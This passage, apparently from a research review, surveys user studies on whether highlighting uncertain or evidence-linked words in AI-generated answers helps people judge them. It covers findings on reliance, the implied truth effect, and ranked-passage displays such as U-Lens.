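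Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also found little benefit from highlighting. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw plain advice, while others saw advice with its uncertain words highlighted, advice with a disclaimer, or hints instead of a direct answer. The three changes to the plain advice generally made people rely less on it, whether it was good or bad. Highlighting had the smallest effect and lowered people's opinion of the advice. Only the disclaimer helped people tell when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions.

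Neither experiment tests highlights from a good source-based detector. The generator's own uncertainty predicts errors poorly, and no task asked people to compare a text with its source. The results do show that drawing attention to doubtful words isn't enough to make people better at judging an answer.

### Trust in unmarked text

Highlights may also make the rest of the text look safe. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked part, and that this is most dangerous when a model confidently repeats the same false claim. A participant in the study behind *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights fallacious arguments on web pages, raised the same concern. When some content carries a warning, people overestimate the accuracy of content without one, which psychologists call the implied truth effect.

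In GenAudit, Flan-UL2 marked 16 of the 40 wrong words per 1,000, leaving 24 unmarked. A reader who checked only the marked words would miss more than half of the errors, as well as any omissions, which no highlight can show.

It is unclear how strongly the effect applies to highlighted answers. The experiments on uncertainty mostly measure whether people accept a whole answer, so they don't separate errors in marked text from errors in unmarked text. The higher agreement in the group with highlighted words would fit the effect, since most words in an answer have little or no red behind them, but Villavicencio and colleagues did not test this explanation.

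Highlights that point to evidence can also mislead. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with or without coloured marks that linked facts in the answer to facts in the question. The marks helped them confirm right answers faster but made them more likely to accept wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on AI answers about a document and were associated with poorer error detection. Showing people relevant passages from the document reduced their reliance.

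A better design may give readers fewer places to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to mark whatever they doubted in long answers. Some marked single words, while others marked whole passages or the relation between two statements. Like the annotators of error datasets, they were often unsure how much to mark. The resulting tool ranks doubtful passages, explains each one and suggests what to do about it.

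Mei and colleagues compared this tool with labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. Their 18 participants could make only a limited number of checks on each text before passing it on to a teammate. With the ranked list, they checked more efficiently, prioritized better and found the work less demanding. Both displays used the same model to score sentences and phrases, so the gain probably came from the presentation. But the study was small and didn't test text without warnings, so it can't show whether either display is better than plain text.
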